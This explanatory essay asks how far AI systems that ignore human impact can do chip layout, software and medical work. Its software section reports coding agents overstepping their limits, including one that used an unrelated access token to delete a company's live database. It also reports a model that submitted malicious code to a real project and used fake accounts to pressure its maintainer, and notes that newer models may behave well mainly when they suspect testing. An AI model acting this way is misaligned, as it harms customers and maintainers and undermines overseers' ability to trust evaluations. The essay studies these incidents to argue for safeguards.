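In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat human ones on all key measures. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego published a test in which the method did not beat established ones. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) combined that test with an unpublished Google study and concluded that the method was worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter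 about which ones it keeps.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not run AlphaChip properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chips (20 blocks in the *Nature* study). The team had also used 26 programs to collect experience where Google used 512, and 8 graphics processors where Google used 16. Finally, they said the team had stopped training too early and tested the method on older chip technologies.

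The evidence on Google's side includes a 2020 blind comparison of layouts for 20 blocks of its AI chips. Engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to one commercial program's by 13 to 4, with three ties, and to another's by 15 to 1, with four ties. Google then used AlphaChip for 10 blocks in one generation of these chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that.

The San Diego team ran new experiments to answer the criticism. They used Google's pre-trained model, 256 collecting programs, twice the suggested amount of training and some chips in 7-nanometre technology. Across nine test cases, simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six and pre-trained AlphaChip in two. AlphaChip did better than annealing on one measure of timing in six of the nine. On the larger designs, human experts beat it in five of six cases. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, show how poorly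 the proxy can predict the quality of the finished chip:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire in the finished layout (metres) | Total timing shortfall (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 |

The timing shortfall adds up how late signals arrive, and lower is better in every column. The human expert had the worst proxy cost but the best timing, while simulated annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst timing. This test used an old 45-nanometre technology, which Goldie and colleagues consider unrepresentative. In a 7-nanometre version, the human layout still had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's (1.186 against 0.908) but needed 27% less wire.

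Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with fairly low proxy costs. In a random pair, the layout with the lower proxy cost would have less wire about 70% of the time, but better worst-case timing only about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar analysis in the earlier study because it left out layouts with high proxy costs. Leaving them out probably does weaken the relationship, but engineers need the proxy mainly for choosing among good layouts.

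The dispute is unresolved. *Nature* investigated the original paper and published an addendum in 2024, but did not retract the paper. Goldie and colleagues accuse Markov of failing to disclose that he had co-written the unpublished study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The journal that published his critique has attached a notice that it is investigating. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders. Madden, a critic quoted in *Communications of the ACM*, wondered why Google didn't simply run the public benchmarks itself. Google's use of AlphaChip shows that the layouts work, but there is no public evidence that they are better than those from good conventional software.

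The proxy predicts timing badly because it simplifies the physics, which has little to do with blindness to people. A model of what engineers believe would not make a signal arrive sooner. Researchers are trying several remedies. *DiversePlace* (2026) aims to keep a varied set of good layouts, because nobody can measure the final quality until later. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) learns its objective from experts' layouts, so that it can reflect factors that wirelength misses, such as power delivery. This creates a hidden human channel, since the system learns what experts tend to do, but the useful part of that knowledge is about chips.

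AI now also does chip design work well beyond placement. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in the company's own Jalapeño chip. In August, the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI had designed and verified a whole AI chip in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. At the time, the chip was running on reprogrammable hardware and had not yet been manufactured. When an AI does this much of the work, the chip is more likely to lack anything the specification leaves out.

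### The attacker missing from the specification

A chip can be fast, efficient and correct but still unsafe if someone wants to steal the information on it. For example, an electronic lock might take slightly longer to reject a code when more of its digits are right. The lock meets an obvious specification, because it never opens for a wrong code, but an attacker can learn part of the right code from the delay.

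Spectre is a much subtler leak of this kind, which Paul Kocher and other researchers disclosed in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, so its final answers are still correct. However, the discarded work can change which data are in the processor's fast memory, and this affects how long later operations take. A hostile program may be able to use these timing differences to infer data it has no permission to read. Processors from Intel, AMD and Arm were vulnerable, and engineers had been designing processors to start instructions early in this way since the 1990s.

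Chips also leak information through their power use and the radio waves they give off, and layout can make this worse. In 2004, Kris Tiri and Ingrid Verbauwhede described a defence in which two wires carry each secret bit, and exactly one of them switches, whatever the bit's value. This keeps power use the same for a 0 and a 1, but only if the two wires are closely matched. Suppose one layout makes both wires 10 units long, and another makes them 6 and 12. The second layout uses 18 units of wire instead of 20, so a program that minimises wirelength will choose it, and the chip's power use will then depend on the secret bit.

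A chip layout that lets someone learn a password by measuring the chip's power use is the strongest counterexample to the idea that chip design can tolerate AI blindness to human impact, because the layout is harmful only if a hostile person uses the chip or gets near it. No list of ordinary physical goals, such as speed, power and heat, would reveal the problem. An AI without a model of people has no reason to suspect that anyone would try this.

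Yet a specification can protect against attackers without describing how they think. Let p be the information that anyone may know, s the secret, and O everything that an outsider could observe, including timing and power use. The chip is safe if, for every p and every pair of possible secrets s and s′,

O(p, s) = O(p, s′)

If the observations are the same whatever the secret is, no attacker, however skilled, can learn anything about the secret from them. A blind AI could treat this condition like any other mathematical requirement. In the layout example, a rule that paired wires must match within a small tolerance would make it choose the 20-unit version.

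The weak point is the list of observations in O. A chip vulnerable to Spectre passes if the list contains only the processor's final answers, but fails if it also includes timing. A blind AI could help by searching for every physical quantity that varies with the secret, since this requires knowledge of electronics, not of thieves. But someone first has to tell it which data are secret and where an outsider might be able to take measurements.

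Perfect secrecy would also slow a chip down considerably, and real chips always leak a little information, so someone has to decide how much speed to give up for protection. Suppose one processor runs at a speed of 100 but leaks, and a safer one runs at 80. A data centre that rents the same machine to strangers should probably choose the safer one. A laboratory that runs only its own weather simulations on an isolated machine could choose the faster one. A blind AI with a strict secrecy rule would choose the safer processor for both, slowing the laboratory's work by a fifth. Without the rule, it would choose the faster one for both and expose the data of the data centre's customers.

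Laying out a chip that handles no secrets is therefore close to a task that can tolerate AI blindness to human impact, apart from any harm in what people use the chip for. If the chip does handle secrets, the task can tolerate that blindness only if the specification covers leaks, and people still have to decide how much speed to give up to prevent them.

### Who has to foresee the harm

Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, argue that AI agents in engineering still depend on people for objectives, expert knowledge and validation. A blind AI depends on them even more, because it can't notice when its instructions omit something people care about. But people can overlook a harm too, even when they know that others might get hurt.

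In the early 1970s, James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and concluded that they posed no conceivable hazard. He understood people as well as anyone does, but he didn't know about the reaction with ozone. Chip designers knew about thieves long before the Spectre attack was disclosed in 2018, but they overlooked how a processor's discarded guesses could reveal secrets through timing. In both cases, the hard part was finding the mechanism. An AI with an excellent grasp of chemistry or electronics might have found it if somebody had asked where the gas goes or what the timing depends on.

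Leaded petrol was different, because doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive, tetraethyl lead, at a refinery in New Jersey, and public health experts warned against selling it. The companies that made it sold it anyway, and the United States did not completely ban it from fuel for road vehicles until 1996. An AI that was better at chemistry would not have fixed this, because it would have followed a specification from the same companies. The limits in a specification have to come partly from people who don't profit from the product, such as toxicologists, security researchers and the residents who will drink the water.

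## Software engineering as an intermediate case

Blindness to human impact matters much more for some software engineering tasks than for others, and one programmer may do both kinds in a day. An AI with this blindness could speed up a calculation about as well as any other AI, but it would probably write a poor cancellation page. A company may therefore be able to give such an AI some of its code but not the rest.

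### Five tasks, from calculation to interface

Five common software tasks are listed here roughly from most to least tolerant of blindness to human impact: speeding up a numerical routine, writing a library, migrating live data, contributing to a project run by strangers and designing a user interface. The order is a judgement, because nobody has compared a coding system that doesn't model people with an otherwise identical one that does.

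Suppose a weather service has a correct but slow routine that adds up millions of numbers, and an AI has to write a faster one that gives the same answers. The old routine can supply unlimited test cases, so human needs matter only in deciding which answers count as the same. Computers round their results, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. Faster routines often add numbers in a different order, so somebody has to decide how large a difference the forecasters can accept. Once the specification includes that figure, the task can tolerate an AI that is blind to human impact. Code that handles secrets is an exception, because a faster password check may leak information through its timing, as a chip can.

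A library is a collection of code that other programmers call from their own programs. A blind system could write the algorithms, but it would be worse at anticipating how programmers will misunderstand the library's behaviour. If a library converts "03/04/2026" into a date, an American programmer will expect 4 March and a British one 3 April. The library can pass all its tests under either reading, and the mistake may show up only when somebody misses an appointment. Programmers also come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised, such as the order in which a function lists its results. Strict rules can replace much of the missing foresight. For example, the library could reject ambiguous dates and keep its behaviour unchanged between major versions, though this would make it less convenient and harder to improve.

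Migrating live data means moving it to a new format or machine while customers go on using it. Most of the specification is formal, since a program can check that every record arrives exactly once and intact. But a system blind to human impact has no reason to avoid a car-hire company's busy Saturday morning, and it can't tell which of two damaged tables somebody will miss. It could find the quiet hours from a log of past traffic, which amounts to a very simple model of human behaviour. A wrong guess matters less if someone can reverse it, so good backups can make this task much more tolerant of blindness.

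To contribute to a project run by strangers, an AI has to write code that the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, are willing to look after for years. They write down some of their preferences and leave others unstated. They may reject a working change because it is too long or extends a feature they plan to remove. The task also rewards influence over people, because a contributor can get a change accepted either by improving it or by wearing the maintainers down.

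Interface design is the least tolerant of the five tasks, because an interface works only if people understand it. A blind system would have little to go on beyond general rules, such as those about text size. Another problem, shared with marketing, is that a company can profit when its users make mistakes.

### What tests leave out

Programmers mostly check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. These tests cover only the requirements somebody thought to include. For example, a test of whether customers can cancel will pass if the cancel button works, even if the button is six screens deep.

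The research organisation METR (2026) measured how often the maintainers of a software project would accept code that passes its tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which automated tests grade each solution. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

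That figure is already adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. METR also resubmitted 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes won approval 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores with maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

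Some rejections reflected the maintainers' preferences, such as when code was too wordy or ignored the project's standards. In others, the code did not fix the problem or broke something else, and better knowledge of people would do little to prevent those failures. The gap therefore does not measure how much blindness hurts performance. The models in the study were also not blind, since they had read a great deal of human code and discussion, but they still misjudged what the maintainers wanted.

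METR also points out that the AI systems had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. Much of what maintainers want comes out in that conversation. OpenAI similarly notes that people originally wrote the problem descriptions in coding benchmarks for one another, often in the middle of long exchanges, so the description, the accepted code and the tests do not always match. A test can also be too strict because it was written to check one particular solution. A blind system could still use a comment as specific as "use the existing function", but "this feels clumsy" would not help it much.

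Security is another requirement that tests often miss. A test of a search box may check that "blue shoes" finds blue shoes, but not what happens when someone types a command that the database will execute. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Songwen Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 200 feature requests from open-source projects. They chose requests that human programmers had originally implemented with a security flaw. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure.

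That figure comes from a model that is now old, and it probably overstates the danger in ordinary code because the researchers picked requests that people had got wrong. As with chips, the specification can guard against many attackers with rules that don't mention them, such as "never run text from a user as a command". A blind system could apply that rule everywhere, perhaps more consistently than a person would. AI systems are also now very good at finding the flaws that remain.

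Rules cover part of accessibility too. The main international guidelines require a minimum contrast between ordinary text and its background:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05) ≥ 4.5

L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Grey text with a brightness of 0.30 on a white page has a contrast of 1.05 / 0.35 = 3, so it fails. At 0.15, the contrast is 5.25 and the text passes. A system blind to human impact can calculate this without knowing what it is like to have poor eyesight. It can also check that every image has a written description for a screen reader to speak aloud. But it can't tell whether "photo of car" is enough for somebody choosing between two cars.

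People who understand others well often miss such problems too. In 2025, Peya Mowar and colleagues studied 16 developers with no accessibility training who used AI coding assistants. The developers didn't ask for accessible code, skipped manual steps such as replacing placeholder text, and couldn't tell whether the result met accessibility guidelines. A standing rule in the specification would have helped with the first two problems, whoever wrote the code.

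### Manipulative interfaces

An interface can meet every accessibility rule and still manipulate its users. Veronika Krauß and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to build pages for a fictitious online shop. The participants then used neutral language, without asking for deception, to request changes that would serve a business goal, such as making a sale more likely. All 20 pages contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five. GPT-4 gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern.

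In another 2025 study, Ziwei Chen and colleagues had four families of models generate 312 components of shopping sites, such as search boxes and product reviews. Over a third contained at least one manipulative pattern, often hidden information or false urgency. The rate was higher for components in which the company had its own interest. This study's rates can't be compared with the rate Krauß and colleagues found, because they pushed the model towards sales. Neither study is strong evidence about the newest models.

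These models learned from a web full of countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes, so they could have copied the patterns without any plan to manipulate anyone. Whether a blind system would be safer depends on how its developers train it. It would not start out knowing how to exploit impatience or fear, but it could still arrive at manipulative designs through trial and error. Suppose a program tries 1,000 versions of a subscription page on real visitors and keeps whichever version loses the fewest subscribers. If pages with an obvious cancel button lose 5% of subscribers a month and pages that hide it lose 3%, the program will hide the button. It can do this without any concept of a frustrated customer, because the visitors' clicks give it indirect information about how people react, and it selects pages only for how well they retain subscribers.

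A company that doesn't want its system to make cancelling harder can refuse to optimise for fewer cancellations, or it can add a limit such as "cancelling must take no more screens than subscribing". A system blind to human impact can enforce that limit by counting screens. But a person still has to review the page, because the system would be much worse at noticing that a button labelled "No, I enjoy wasting money" is meant to shame people. The button adds no screens and breaks no rule about contrast.

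### Coding agents that deleted live data

A reviewer can reject a bad page before users see it, but an agent with access to a live system can do harm before anyone reviews its work. One such agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatched credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access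 token in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which wiped the live database in nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote this before the data was restored, and Railway disagrees with parts of it. According to Crane, every Railway token had full permissions, and Railway stored backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too and left only a copy from three months earlier. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process did not make it obvious which one to choose, and this token had access to the whole account. Railway also kept off-site backups, and the deletion had only made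 the customer's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane, and that Crane confirmed the recovery. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than the first reports implied, though the rental firms' Saturday was still disrupted.

Many people thought Crane was blaming the wrong party. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how online opinion turned against the founder. In their view, the failure lay in permissions and backups, and any careless script could have sent the same command. They seem right about prevention. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the deletion, and a delay before permanent deletion would have made it easy to reverse,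 whatever the agent knew or cared about.

A model of the affected customers probably would not have prevented the deletion by itself. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. An AI's account of its own conduct can be wrong, but if this one is accurate, the agent was missing a fact about Railway's storage. It could not have learned that fact from knowing how much a rental firm needs its bookings. Claude Opus 4.6 also already had a detailed model of people and written rules against destructive commands, but it deleted the volume anyway.

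Knowledge of customers could still have helped indirectly, by making the agent more careful. Suppose it had estimated a 2% chance that the volume was live, and customers would lose 1,000 hours of work if a live database were deleted. The expected loss from deleting the volume would then be 20 hours, while checking takes a few minutes. Abdelwahab writes that agents have no real sense of "blast radius", or how far an action's damage could spread, and can call a destructive command without registering that a business depends on the data. But the agent could make the same calculation from a label on the volume, such as "live data, severe loss if deleted", without any description of a customer. A rule against deleting anything it can't restore would also make it more careful.

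Later deletions fit this reading. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. This time backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov also draws a lesson about unlimited permissions. A case from September seems to have even less to do with knowledge of people. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a Windows feature that makes one folder point to another. A program that empties such a folder without checking for the link may delete the files in the folder it points to.

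A model of people would prevent some deletions, though. Suppose an agent has to free up space and finds a table of bookings from 2019 that no program has opened for years. It knows exactly what the table is and correctly predicts that nothing will break. An agent that knew about tax inspections might keep the table or ask the accountant, while one blind to human impact would delete it. This kind of mistake is harder to prevent with labels, because somebody has to foresee every use people may have for old data.

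### An attack on a real maintainer

The deletions do not clearly show whether the agents lacked knowledge of people or had it and failed to act on it. An incident in July 2026 gives better evidence, because researchers later replayed it with different information. It happened at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

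The test was deliberately permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

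During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" belonging to the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were fictional, this would be a sort of local blindness that better information should have corrected. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

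They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of information, from none of the additions to all 16. They counted the model as continuing if it completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the task's scope. After about four additions, it usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions.

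Mythos 5's answers showed that it could predict the effect on the maintainer, which a blind system could not have done. The prediction made no measurable difference to what it did, so it behaved much more like an indifferent AI than a blind one. An instruction changed its behavior far more than information did. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. That is still a lot for a direct prohibition, though in practice such a rule would more often come from the user or the developer than from a summary.

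Pure indifference doesn't fully explain this behaviour either, because a system that gave people no weight would have no need to conclude that its target was fake, and Mythos 5 kept doing so on bad evidence. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its responses it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial. All 15 kinds of invalid justification the researchers listed favoured the answer that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help complete tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

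Another possibility is that the knowledge did not come up while the model was working. The models that attacked in the replays considered harm to real people at some point in 11% to 57% of their attacks, depending on the model. An AI that can foresee harm when asked, but rarely considers it unprompted, may cause as much damage as one that can't foresee it. Requiring such an AI to check for harm before each risky step might help, but telling it more about people is unlikely to.

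Sometimes a model's false belief comes from the people running the test. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, they had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Better information might well have made a difference there.

In the July incident, a truly human-blind AI could hardly have invented a crowd of reviewers to pressure a maintainer, because that requires some understanding of how people give in to pressure. It could still have submitted the malicious code, which requires knowledge of software, and it would not have known that this was wrong unless the task's scope ruled it out.

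Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task:

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
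| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried the attack, mostly because it expected it to be difficult. A more capable model with the same priorities might have gone ahead. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be an underestimate, because most of its runs ended early when they reached the limit on reasoning length.

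The low rates for newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may behave well mainly when they think someone is checking. GPT-6 Astra might act differently on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. All these figures come from security challenges, where the task is to break into systems, and models may behave quite differently in ordinary programming.

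### Measures that make coding tasks more tolerant

Limits on what an agent can reach are the most reliable measure, because they work whether the agent is blind, indifferent or mistaken. A company can give the agent a copy of the system with invented customers and an access token that works only on that copy. It also has to keep other tokens out of the files the agent can read, since an agent destroyed PocketOS's database with a token meant for managing web addresses. UK AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

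Written rules offer weaker protection. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems that carry out its commands should do the enforcing. The three runs in which Mythos 5 attacked despite a plain prohibition support this. Labels are even weaker against an indifferent agent, which may read "customer data" and proceed anyway, but they can give a blind agent some of the information it lacks.

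The ability to undo a mistake reduces the harm from almost any wrong guess. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) changed its system so that volumes deleted by a program stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already did. Suppose a permanent loss creates 1,000 hours of work for customers and a quick recovery creates 20. If somebody notices in time in 95% of cases, the expected work falls from 1,000 hours to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69 hours. PocketOS's customers noticed the next morning, but nobody would miss the bookings from 2019 within two days, so rarely used data also needs backups that last for months and that the agent can't delete.

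Engineers can rehearse an entire database migration on a copy and have a program compare every record before anyone switches over. They can also keep the old database until customers have used the new one for a while. With those precautions and a schedule from someone who knows when customers are busy, a blind system could probably do most migrations nearly as well as any other system. A software library needs a full set of compatibility tests and firm rules about ambiguous inputs.

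Contributions to other people's projects are harder to protect, because the maintainers have not agreed to anyone's safety measures. A sensible arrangement is for the agent to write the code and a named person to submit it, answer questions and accept a refusal. The agent then has no way to pressure anybody, and the person can turn a vague complaint into a requirement the agent can use. This takes the person's time, and someone who approves hundreds of changes a day will soon stop reading them.

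Interface design is among the software tasks that least tolerate blindness to human impact, even with good rules, because its specification is mostly about how people react. A blind system could generate layouts that meet fixed limits on contrast, text size and the number of screens. Designers would then have to watch people use the layouts and describe what went wrong, and repeat this for each new kind of product.

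## Medicine and the behaviour of patients and clinicians

A correct diagnosis helps only if the patient reports the right symptoms, understands the advice, trusts it and follows it. A clinician who uses an AI must also accept its good suggestions and reject its bad ones. Suppose an AI's medical reasoning is perfect and each of these five steps independently goes right 90% of the time. The patient then benefits in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. More knowledge of disease can't raise that figure, but making one step certain would raise it to about 66%.

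### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of a language model's medical knowledge fails to reach its user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each.

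The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups talked to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

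| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right response, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

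Communication failed in both directions. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time when a participant described it. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

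Small differences in wording also changed the advice people received. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A system can therefore imitate a patient fluently and still have a poor model of how people behave.

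The participants were not ill, and might have behaved differently if they had been afraid or in pain. None of the three models was blind to people, since all had learned from human text. The experiment shows that the task depends heavily on people, but it does not show how much worse a blind system would have done.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

That experiment used models from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current ones, so it is not known whether the gap has closed. The nearest follow-up is a much larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot that discussed their real symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and they were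 on average about 28% more accurate.

One interviewing version asked the same questions whatever the user replied, and it also beat the user-led version. Versions based on standard medical questions did about as well as versions that chose their own questions. These results are encouraging for a system blind to people, because doctors can write a list of questions into a specification. The system would still have to interpret the answers, and people describe pain in many different ways.

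Breda and colleagues also found that the chatbot's diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But the researchers did not measure whether users understood the diagnoses or made better decisions, and they had no comparison group without AI. The study therefore suggests a remedy for missing information but does not show how users respond to the advice.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) similarly argues that in the earlier failures, the models had enough knowledge to ask patients for missing information but no objective to do so. If this is right, these systems were closer to indifferent than to blind, and instructing them to ask questions could help more than giving them further knowledge of people.

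Other tests from 2026 still show weaknesses. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), all 14 models scored lower when interviewing patients than when retrieving information from medical records, by an average of 26.4 percentage points. The gap was only slightly smaller for the stronger commercial models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was.

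*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department, the service recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead. When family or friends in a scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of the failure measured in such tests comes from their design.

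Results from a real clinic are more reassuring. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for a preset safety reason, though they corrected or added to up to six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study had no comparison group, and every patient saw a doctor within days, so a misunderstanding had less chance to do harm.

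Good advice also has to change what the patient does. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. The sample is small and the answers don't show whether the advice was right, but an AI that assumed everyone would follow its advice would have been wrong.

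### Clinicians who ignore or over-rely on AI

Doctors also struggle to use an AI's advice well, even though they know far more medicine than the public. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, though they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

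In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer questions, look at an AI's answers and cited sources, and then keep or change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

Doctors seemed to give up correct answers because of the AI's citations. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one did. The study did not randomly assign supportive citations, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. All the doctors had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, a common precaution against over-reliance, but this did not prevent the reversals.

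Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI could consult ChatGPT about six cases. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

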